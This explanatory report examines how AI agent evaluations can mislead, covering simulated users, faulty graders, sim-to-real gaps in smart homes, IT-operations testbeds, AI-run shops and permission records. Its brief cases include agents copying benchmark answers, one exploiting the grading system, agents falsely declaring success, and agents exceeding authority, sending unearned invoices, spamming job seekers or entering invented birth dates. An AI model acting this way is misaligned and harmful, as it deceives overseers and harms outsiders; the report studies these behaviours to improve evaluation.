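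People and simulated users also behaved differently in the conversations:

| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| User messages containing a question | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| User messages containing a polite phrase | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| Failed conversations in which the agent was at fault | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Failed conversations in which the user was at fault | 40.0% | 62.2% |

The last two rows come from 45 failed conversations of each kind, which the researchers classified by hand. A company that relied on the simulation would focus on improving the agent's execution, although most failures with people began with a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. However, the participants were following a script, and some of their errors were departures from it. Real customers have no script, so the share of user errors in a live shop could be quite different.

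Agents newer than GPT-4o have the same problem. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 375 tasks from the current τ family with seven different simulated users. Across the simulated users, its average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and its success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. They ran each task only once per simulated user, so chance contributes to these ranges.

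Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated users obeyed their own instructions. In 24.4% of the runs that the agent passed, the user had broken at least one. In one telecom task, the simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but never did, and the run still counted as a success. A language model wrote and applied the criteria for these checks, and it missed some violations. A mechanical check of the telecom runs found 54 in which the user had skipped a required action, and 23 of these had passed all of the language model's criteria.

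Following instructions and resembling people are different standards for a simulated user. The people in Seshadri and colleagues' study often departed from their scripts, so a perfectly obedient simulated user would be less lifelike in that respect. Obedience matters more when testing whether an agent can gather information that the customer withholds until asked, while resemblance matters more when predicting how many refunds will go wrong next month.

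### When the grader is wrong

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a grading fault that raised success rates by almost 30 percentage points. τ-bench's grader finds the correct final state by resetting the database and running the reference actions in it, but it never restores the version the agent left. Sierra's own test program is unaffected because it uses the verdict computed from the agent's version. Chen's evaluation harness, however, scored each run again after the conversation had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the grader compared that solution with itself, and even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

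Across 4,320 runs with four agents, the recorded success rate was 94.3%. Chen replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database and regraded the runs, and the rate fell to 65.5%. The 33,402 replayed tool results matched the recorded ones exactly, which is good evidence that the correction is sound.

The fault also distorted the comparison between agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, 98.0%, although its lead was too small to be meaningful. After the correction it was third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6 points). A company choosing between the two on the faulty scores would have had no reason to prefer Qwen3.7-Plus.

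Evaluators can find such faults by giving the grader runs whose correct verdict they know. A run that follows the reference actions exactly must pass, and on any task that requires a change to the database, a run that changes nothing must fail. Chen adds checks on the database itself, for example that grading the same run twice gives the same verdict.

Chen planted seven kinds of faults in graders for three sets of tasks to measure how well these checks work. The eight checks together caught 54 of the 57 planted faults that demonstrably changed a grader's behaviour. Runs that did nothing, or stated the right answers without acting, exposed 15 faults that every other check missed. The correct reference runs exposed several faults, all of which other checks also caught. Chen invented all the faults, so the detection rate may not hold for faults that nobody has anticipated.

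Correct reference runs also can't expose errors in the answer key, because a run that follows a wrong key still passes. Kirgis and colleagues found nine airline tasks with this problem, where the expected actions contradicted the policy. To catch such errors, someone has to compare the key with the policy.

Even with a sound grader, a score depends on settings that have little to do with the agent's ability. Chen translated one agent's reading material into Chinese but left names, orders and products in English. Translating only the tool descriptions raised the agent's success rate by 9.6 percentage points over the English version, while translating the policy and error messages as well raised it by only 5.6 points. Much of the change may have come from a drop in stalled runs, in which the agent sent a string of nearly empty replies without calling a tool. Stalled runs fell from 9.8% to 0.7%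 of all runs with translated tool descriptions.

When Chen changed the language of the simulated customer instead, the share of stalled runs rose from 6.5% to 13.2% on retail tasks but fell from 9.7% to 4.3% on airline tasks, so the results don't establish that this agent works better in Chinese. The comparison between English and translated documents is also uncertain because the tests ran at least a day apart, and the company serving the model may have changed it in between. A safer conclusion is that a shop that translates its customer chat but keeps its tools in English should test that combination, because neither the all-English nor the all-Chinese score predicts how it will perform.

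### What the logs add to the score

Two runs with the same score can differ in ways that matter to an operator. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend reading the logs, which record what the agent received, each step it took and how the grader reached its verdict. They collected examples from several evaluation groups.

Some agents have passed benchmarks by taking shortcuts. Web-browsing agents that were supposed to research answers found the benchmark's answers in a public repository and copied them. Coding agents on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, looked up the fix in a later version of the project. These agents showed some skill, but their scores overstate how well they would research a new question or fix a new bug.

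Other runs ended before the agent had finished. Most tests limit an agent's time, steps or spending, and count an agent that reaches the limit as failing, just like one that gives a wrong answer. A slightly faster agent can then score much higher because it finishes just in time. In one set of cybersecurity tests, success rates kept rising as the limit grew to 50 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). A low score under a small limit is weak evidence of what the same agent could do if left running for a week.

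Evaluators can also use logs to find obstacles that exist only in the test. On one cybersecurity benchmark, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. One airline task in τ-bench requires a cabin upgrade, but the upgrade tool changed the price without changing the cabin. An agent that gave up and asked for a human would have been right, but an evaluator looking only at scores would consider it weak.

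Reading thousands of logs by hand is impractical, and language models are only partly reliable at it. Kirgis and colleagues asked two models to find the faulty airline tasks and compared the answers with their own manual check. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine sound ones. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. A team at Amazon that had examined the same 50 tasks reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on 41. A model is therefore a good first filter, but people should confirm what it flags. They should also check whether suspicious behaviour occurred in runs that passed, because a shortcut that appears only in failed runs hasn't inflated the score.

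Caban proposes a rule of thumb for combining such errors, which is that a result's validity is at most the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulated users and its grading. If these lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The rule usefully warns against treating each fault as minor, but nobody has shown how to measure the three factors on a common scale. It also doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low. Faulty tasks lowered the airline scores and a misused grader raised Chen's retail scores, so a benchmark with both problems could produce a plausible score by accident.

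### How a simulated user changes apparent autonomy

Most of these studies focus on success rates. How much the human contributes to each success matters more for evaluating autonomy, and a simulated human can contribute too much or too little.

The best measurements come from Jain and Sandhu, who explicitly instructed their simulated users to wait until the agent asked for a piece of information. The simulated users' most common fault was giving it too early. One customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number that the task expected the agent to request. Early disclosure had little effect on the agent's success rate, which was about 4 points lower on average but higher in some comparisons. But in successful runs where users disclosed information early, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average.

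A talkative user volunteers information that an agent would otherwise have to ask for. An evaluator who measures how much help the agent needs by counting its questions would miss this information and wrongly conclude that the agent is more independent with a talkative user.

That conclusion is an inference, because Jain and Sandhu measured tool calls, questions and success but did not assign levels of autonomy. Their simulated users were also customers, not supervisors. A test of autonomy should count questions to each group separately, because asking a customer for an order number is a normal part of the refund agent's job, while asking a clerk whether to pay is a sign that the agent depends on oversight.

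The inference has even less direct support for simulated supervisors, because none of these studies tested a model in the role of a clerk who approves or rejects actions. In the shop's invented assisted evaluation, a clerk's approvals raised the success rate from 72% to 81%, which put the agent at level 4 for a threshold of 80%. If a language model played the clerk and approved everything, it would stop no wrong payments, so the success rate in the second round would stay at 72% and the agent would drop to level 3. If the evaluator counted rejections instead of correct refunds, the same clerk would make the agent look as if it needed no supervision. A simulated clerk with access to the answer key would make the success rate too high, because it would catch every wrong payment, including those that a busy human would miss. The agent might then seem to need only approvals.

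An evaluator can test for these effects with little extra work by keeping the agent and tasks the same and varying the simulated human. One version might volunteer everything and another answer only direct questions, and approvers might range from lenient to strict. For each successful run, the log should record which information the agent asked for, which it found with its tools and which the simulated human volunteered. If the assigned level changes with the simulated human, the evaluator should report the range and have real people play the role in a sample of the tasks before choosing a level.

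## Does success in a simulation carry over to real systems?

Having real people play the customer checks only the simulated customer. The simulated tools and surroundings also need checking, most directly by running the same task in the simulation and on the real system. A validity gap is a difference between settings that makes a result in one suggest something untrue in another. The most important gap for an operator is a false clearance, in which an agent passes in the simulation but fails on the same property in the setting that matters.

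### One light in three settings

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured false clearances in a smart home. They used three settings:

- SimuHome, a simulator in which the home and its devices exist only in software
- Home Assistant, a program that people use to run smart homes, connected to virtual devices
- the same program connected to real lights and door sensors, with a camera aimed at the lights

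In a typical trial, a fixed script or an agent turned a light on or off, and a check followed after a set delay. The researchers then compared the verdicts from two settings. They call the setting that issues the pass the source, and the setting where the agent will work the target. Two probabilities describe how well a verdict carries over:

- verdict fidelity = Pr[source verdict = target verdict]
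- false clearance risk = Pr[target fails | source passes]

Verdict fidelity can be high even when false clearance risk is also high. Suppose the refund agent attempts 100 refunds in a simulation and fails 90, and the same 90 fail in the real shop. If five of the ten simulated passes also fail in the shop, the results match for 95 of the 100 refunds, so verdict fidelity is 95%. But half of the simulated passes were wrong, so false clearance risk is 50%. An operator who is about to release the agent because it passed in simulation needs to know the false clearance risk.

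A bad camera could produce false failures, so Zhan and colleagues required it to qualify in each session. After the brightness had settled, they recorded five frames with the light on and five with it off, and took the median brightness of each set. The camera qualified only if the two medians differed by at least 10 units and by at least 20 times the typical fluctuation within a state. They then fixed the midpoint between the medians as the boundary between "on" and "off". Two early sessions failed such checks, one at dusk because the camera could not separate two lights, and one at midday because the contrast between on and off was too low. When the evidence was missing or unqualified, the researchers recorded the verdict as "abstain", counted it separately and left it out of both probabilities.

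### Why the final state hid the failures

In the main light trials, the simulator passed all 240 on every property. The real light gave four different results:

| Property | Failures among 240 simulated passes | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| The change is complete when the command returns | 240 | 100% |
| The software reports the right state after the set delay | 20 | 8.3% |
| The camera shows the right state after the set delay | 42 | 17.5% |
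| The light ends up in the right state | 0 | 0% |

Every trial had a usable physical verdict, so the denominator is 240 in each row. Because every simulated verdict was a pass, verdict fidelity is 100% minus the false clearance risk, or 82.5% for the camera check.

All 42 failures on camera came from commands to turn a light off, at delays of up to a quarter of a second. The light was still visibly on after the simulator had counted it as off. A check made once the light has settled cannot detect that the change was late, because the light is off by then. In a smaller pilot, the camera showed the light still on in all five "off" trials when checked after 0.1 seconds, but the same trials passed once the light had settled.

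Zhan and colleagues chose lights because their failures are harmless, such as a lamp staying on for an extra quarter of a second. Most household uses depend on the state a device settles into, and the simulator got that state right every time. Timing matters when the agent's next step depends on the device having finished, for example if the agent reports that a heater is off and then locks the house. Some delays are also much longer. When someone switched on a television without using Home Assistant, the software kept reporting the old state, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds.

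For the refund agent, the payment system accepting the refund is also different from the customer having the money. Before comparing settings, the shop has to decide which of these it needs and when to check for it.

The pattern also appeared when an agent chose the actions itself. An agent that first plans and then executes passed 32 runs in simulation. On camera, 12 of those runs failed after the set delay, and none failed once the light had settled. The comparison requires the agent to take the same actions in both settings, which is not guaranteed. Custom agents running a small open model took the expected actions in only 52% to 88% of simulated runs. One of them reached 100% after the researchers switched it to Grok 4.5, but the switch also changed the provider and the serving software.

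### Predicting false clearances

Measuring every device in every home would defeat the purpose of a simulator, so Zhan and colleagues tested whether failures in some trials could predict failures in others. From 586 calibration trials they built a risk profile. It groups simulated passes by the property, the direction or stage of the action, and the chain of devices involved. For each group, the estimated risk is

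*r* = (*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of passes and *k* is how many of them failed in the target setting. The added terms keep small samples from producing false certainty. For example, a group with no failures in 20 passes gets a risk of 2.4% instead of zero.

The researchers then froze the profile and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of it before opening the test data, so they could not adjust the predictions to fit the results. The test used a door sensor that triggers a lamp, a chain they had calibrated with virtual devices but never with physical ones. The passes in this test came from Home Assistant with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

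The camera showed failures in 7 of 36 trials in the first test and 31 of 96 in the second. The Brier score measures how good the predictions were by averaging the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), so a lower score is better.

| Prediction method | Brier score, 36 trials | Brier score, 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (assume 1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
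| Use only the device chain and the delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Look up the past delays of each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting the pass was the worst method in both tests. The risk profile beat the method based on device chain and delay in all eleven sessions, but the simple lookup beat the profile in seven of the eight sessions of the second test. The researchers had controlled the lighting with curtains in those eight sessions, and they hypothesise that memorised delays work well under stable conditions while the profile may cope better with change. Six of the eight sessions also produced identical patterns of results, so together they are weaker evidence than eight independent sessions would be.

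Zhan and colleagues repeated 160 of the earlier light trials in a second simulator, S5-HES, and it revealed none of the errors that the first had missed. S5-HES advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not assess the 40 trials with a delay of 0.05 seconds. On the other 120, the two simulators always produced the same result, including on every trial that the real light failed. Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120), but only because the 40 trials were excluded.

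None of these rates applies to smart homes in general. The evidence for prediction comes from one home and one chain of devices. The false clearance risk on completion was 100% in that home, but a similar audit found no false clearances on completion in 120 trials at an office and 80 in a second home. It also found none on reported state or settled state. The main difference was that the software at the office and second home waited for the device to confirm a change before reporting it. The cameras at those two sites could not time changes of under a second, so the visible delays there remain unknown.

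### Testbeds for IT operations

Matching the trials is relatively easy when the task is turning off a light, which takes one command. It is harder when the task is repairing a failing online service, which can take dozens of steps and may have quite different correct solutions. Evaluators therefore build testbeds from real software, break something on purpose and check whether the agent restores the service. Most of these testbeds use Kubernetes, which runs an application's services across a group of machines.

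ITBench, a 2025 benchmark, counts a fault as repaired when the alert clears. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that an agent can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting services in a loop, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place. The grader causes this false clearance, even though the software under repair is real.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter testbed with 20 tasks. Its three applications are an online shop platform (Saleor), a business management system and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. The researchers insert a fault into the configuration, the program code or the running system, and a load generator imitates user traffic. The agent has a one-hour limit, can read but not edit logs and measurements, and can change only certain parts of the system.

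A repair has to pass two sets of checks. The first measures speed, errors and the share of requests served during 180 seconds of continued traffic after the agent stops. In the second, the evaluation harness restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent stayed within its permissions and left protected data intact, so an agent that clears a queue by deleting customers' orders would fail.

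Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with ten models. The best configuration, using GPT-6 Astra, passed about 64% of its trials. Agents often found the repair but still failed. In 1,638 runs the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 966 of these (59%) passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still draining. Most of the rest failed a safety check, some because the agent changed a setting again after it was already working. One such agent fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

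In 782 failed runs, the agent's change was in place when it declared success but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. A test that checked the settings only at that moment could have counted these runs as successes. The smart-home lights, by contrast, were wrong at first and right later. A late check is therefore not always stricter, and an evaluator may need both early and late checks.

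SREGym compares settings more directly, because Clark and colleagues ran the same 90 problems with and without background disturbances. These disturbances were brief, unrelated faults, such as a crashed service that recovers by itself, and they appeared every five minutes.

| Agent | Model | Correct diagnosis, quiet → noisy | Successful repair, quiet → noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% |
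| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% |

All three agents got worse at diagnosis in the noisy system, because they tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly even when it was noise. Only Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, got much worse at repair. It led on repairs in the quiet system but trailed Claude Code by 15 points in the noisy one, although both used the same model. A company that chose between them on the quiet results would have picked the agent that coped worse with disturbances. These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

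Even a noisy testbed leaves out some of the pressures of live operation. Generated traffic doesn't include customers who complain, retry a payment or give up. Mistakes cost nobody money, and no colleague is changing the same system for another reason. Every Incident-Arena task contains a real fault, so an agent never has to recognise a false alarm and leave the system alone. A more realistic testbed can also give agents more ways to reach the grader. In an earlier version of one Incident-Arena task, an agent exploited a flaw to run code on the part of the system that did the grading.

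Neither study followed its agents into production, so we don't know how likely an agent that passes the tests is to fail there. The scores are better evidence of which repairs fail, and why, than of how many outages an agent could handle alone at a particular company.

### A simulated business and a real shop

Andon Labs tests agents by letting them run businesses, both in simulation and in the real world. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the location, negotiates with suppliers by email and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

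In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its customers were employees, who could ask for products and haggle by chat.

The simulated results improved quickly. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, a French account of Andon Labs' work, dates the first version of Vending-Bench to late 2024, when every model failed. The best model emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had passed the human baseline. On the current version, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averages $8,018 over five runs, and GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515.

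Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the real shop for about a month in the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, and lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, shows that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared under Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

Andon Labs then took on larger businesses. In 2026 it gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a San Francisco shop with two human employees and rent of $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). By April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend. In September, Andon Labs acknowledged that the projects on its platform, which include vending machines,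 the shop and a café, were still losing money, according to the Russian report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).

### What real customers and suppliers brought out

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that the biggest reason for the worse results in the first real shop was that human customers could interact with the agent. Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Better instructions later reduced the discounts, but the employees found other weaknesses:

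- One offered a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its manager, were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.
- Another reported shoplifting. Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the offer was below California's minimum wage.
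- During a vote on a name for the manager agent, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted one way. Claudius then announced that a member of staff had become chief executive, and the project's human overseers had to step in.

These errors involve law, authority and unverified claims, not stocking a vending machine, the skill the simulation scores. Each started with someone trying something the designers hadn't planned for. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the agent harder. Their machine began with $1,000 and, as Futurism reports, went broke after the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

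Agents that contact outsiders can also harm them. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a 72-hour test in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. An agent running Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Another, running Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them unsolicited messages. In Vending-Bench, agents email simulated suppliers, who cannot be harmed, so a high balance does not show that an agent would avoid harming real people.

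Andon Labs has used its experience with real machines to make the simulation harder. Suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 may overcharge or switch the terms of a deal, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. These changes reduce the gap between simulation and reality for problems that someone has already met, but they can't cover unusual requests from employees that nobody has anticipated.

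### Why the profits are not comparable

It would be wrong to subtract the real profits from the simulated ones and call the difference a validity gap. Even the two vending businesses differed in almost every respect:

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Dozens, including GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 |
| Period | One simulated year | Several months |
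| Customers | A program | Office employees, later also journalists |
| Purchases | The agent orders by itself | The agent checks with a human before buying |
| Physical work | Simulated | People deliver goods and stack shelves |

The agent was allowed less autonomy in the real shop because it could not pay for goods itself. People also rescued it from bad deals, so its profit was partly due to them. Andon Market has higher running costs too, with rent of about $250 a day compared with $2 for the simulated machine. An agent that can run the machine at a profit could easily lose money at Andon Market.

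The improvement between the two phases of Project Vend is also hard to explain, because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools, and added two agents to work alongside Claudius. Anthropic considers mandatory checks of prices and delivery times among the most useful changes. The manager agent may not have helped at all. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which may explain part of the improvement.

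The latest real-world test used newer models and gave all of them the same rules. In late November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, and the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to a loss of $2,742:

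| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. It turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three, so the ranking is a poor measure of business skill over such a short period. Few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours, whereas agents in Vending-Bench have a year. The sales figures are a little more informative. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude Fable 5.2's advertisements bought something, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people.

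The agents also differed in exercised autonomy. GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help. Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent and completed tasks that the other two passed to a person, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date. Neon would look best if fewer requests for help counted as better performance, but a business owner might well prefer an agent that stops and asks.

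To find out how much of the difference comes from the simulation itself, Andon Labs would have to compare a simulated shop with a real one, as Zhan and colleagues did with a light. The model, tools, budget, permissions and period would need to be the same in both settings, and evaluators would need to check the same properties in each. These could include profit and narrower properties, such as whether the agent ever sells below cost or accepts a claim of authority without evidence. Narrow properties are easier to match across the two settings, and if the agent passed on one in simulation but failed in the real shop, the operator would know which permission to withhold.

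## How can an agent's integration into a live platform be assessed?

An operator can withhold a permission only if it knows which permissions the agent holds. These depend on how engineers have connected the agent to a particular platform, so the same agent can have quite different powers in two places. An assessor can document the connections in an integration record, which answers six questions:

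- Which data can the agent read?
- Which systems can it change?
- Which credentials (keys, passwords and accounts) does it hold?
- Which of its actions cannot be undone?
- Where does a human have to approve an action?
- What happens when something fails?

Several of these questions match risk factors in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from IMDA, a Singapore government agency. IMDA calls the range of actions open to an agent its "action-space" and, like Feng and colleagues, treats it separately from autonomy.

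### The refund agent's record

For the online shop, the record might look like this (the details are invented):

| | Testbed | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | 500 invented orders | Every customer's orders, address and messages |
| Systems it can change | A copy of the order database and a test payment service | The live order database, the live payment service and outgoing email |
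| Credentials | A test key that moves no money | The live payment key, which the accounting software also uses |
| Actions that cannot be undone | None, because engineers reset the copy every night | Refunds that have reached a bank, and emails |
| Human approval | A script approves refunds above $100 | A clerk approves refunds above $20 in the first month and above $100 after that |
| Failure | The run stops and counts as failed | A payment may go through although no confirmation arrives |

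The model, the instructions and the four tools are the same in both columns. A call to the refund tool changes a number in a copied database in the testbed, but sends money to a bank in production. Suppose a fault makes the agent repeat a $100 refund every ten seconds once the first month is over. After an hour, the testbed contains 360 wrong entries, which disappear overnight, while the live shop has lost $36,000. Each refund is within the $100 limit, so the record should also state whether anything caps the total.

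Failure handling is easy to neglect because a test payment service may always reply. If the live connection drops after the service has paid a refund but before it confirms the payment, the agent receives an error, and trying again could pay the customer twice. Engineers can prevent this by giving each refund an identifier that the payment service accepts only once, but a testbed where the connection never drops won't show whether this safeguard is in place.

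Moving to a live platform also changes the agent's environment. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a summary of the US standards institute's workshop with about 140 experts, includes a grid that classifies access by what the tools permit (reading only, limited changes or unrestricted changes) and whether the environment is trusted. The refund agent can make limited changes in both the testbed and the live shop, but it moves from a trusted environment, where engineers write the messages, to an untrusted one, where anyone can. A live message may contain a prompt injection, which is text meant to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions.

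### Checking the entries

The tool descriptions are a poor basis for the record, because a credential may allow more than the tool that uses it. The refund tool stops at $100, but the live payment key might permit refunds of any size. This makes little difference while the agent can act only through the refund tool, but the agent could exceed the limit if someone later gave it a tool for running code, as could an attacker who obtained the key. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through code with an access token. An assessor who removed only the dedicated tool from the list would underestimate what the agent can read.

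Permissions can also go out of date while an agent is running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns against checking permissions only at start-up. If the shop lowers the refund limit at noon, an agent that loaded its permissions at nine may keep using the old limit for the rest of the day. The paper also warns against shared credentials. Since the refund agent and the accounting software use the same key, the shop may be unable to tell from the payment log which of them issued a refund.

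In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company's support agent sorts tickets and looks up account details. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the company added without a thorough review, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Although the scenario is hypothetical, it gives assessors a good reason to record both the agent's tools and the systems its environment can reach.

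For approvals, the assessor should note whether software enforces the rule or the agent's written instructions merely state it. IMDA prefers enforcement by software where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" its instructions. It also recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment. The shop could try to refund $101 on an employee's own order without approval, and to open the payroll records with the agent's credentials. Both attempts should fail. An assessor can find the approval rule by reading the code, but not what the live key allows, because someone sets its permissions in the payment company's account.

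IMDA's framework also contains a worked example of choosing where humans approve. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores produced three groups:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
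|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Resolve the request without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

The example shows a useful method, but IMDA gives no error rates for the agent. Dayos also considers every action in the largest group reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. Staff can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but they cannot recover data that someone has already copied. Because audits take place every two weeks, a mistake could remain in place for that long. The record should therefore include how soon anyone would notice an error and what effects would remain after it was reversed.

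### What a count of public tools measures

An integration record covers one agent on one platform. A study by Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, comes closer to an overview of what agents in general could be connected to. Stein collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Developers package these tools in programs called MCP servers, and the collection covers 19,388 servers published between November 2024 and February 2026.

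A language model then sorted the tools using NIST's categories. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 classifications and agreed with 81% of them.

| | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
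| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. The share rose at least as steeply among tools published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%, so hobby projects don't explain the growth.

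These figures are based on downloads, so they measure which tools developers install, not what agents do with them. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers. The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server contains one tool for reading a calendar and nine for changing it, a developer who installs it just to read the calendar adds one perception tool and nine action tools to the total. The 65% therefore depends partly on how developers group tools into servers. The figure also omits tools that companies build privately, which probably include many of those connected to customer accounts.

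The count also doesn't show whether actions need a person's approval. Two shops could download the same payment tool, and one might require a clerk to approve every payment while the other required no approval.

Public servers with tools for making payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 34-fold. This is an early sign of what agents could be permitted to do, and Stein developed the method partly to help British financial authorities anticipate such changes. However, the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers grew at roughly the same rate as public tools overall. The count also doesn't show how many payments agents made, if any.

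### How teams restrict agents in production

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how companies limit those already at work. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six running pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and based their main survey results on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so individual figures come from smaller samples.

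| Finding | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps before a human intervenes | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Fewer than 5 steps before a human intervenes | 47% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Humans check the results | 74% | 31 surveyed systems |
| A language model checks the results | 52% | 31 surveyed systems |
| The agent retrieves confidential data | 69% | 29 surveyed systems |
| The main users are employees | 52% | 67 surveyed systems |
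| The agent follows a fixed workflow | 16 teams | 20 interviewed teams |
| The agent has read-only access | 6 teams | 20 interviewed teams |

In a fixed workflow, developers decide the order of the main steps in advance. One team's insurance agent always looks up coverage, then reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot change the order, which limits its designed autonomy even when no human is present.

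The read-only agents leave consequential actions to people. For example, one agent investigates faults in online services and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Three other teams tested their agents' changes in isolated or simulated systems before applying them. One team built a wrapper interface, a layer of simplified commands that hides the production tools' details from the agent. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. These counts come from open-ended interviews, so other teams may use the same restrictions but not have mentioned them.

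The 68% describes how long agents run, not how much damage they could do. An agent that reads 50 documents before it consults anyone may be harmless, while the refund agent can send money in a single step. An integration record should contain both limits because they protect against different things.

Human checking is common, but the 74% includes experts who review results during development, so it doesn't mean that people approve every action in three-quarters of systems. Respondents could also select several methods. The sample of 31 is small, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 57% to 86%. The interval for the step limit is roughly 56% to 79%.

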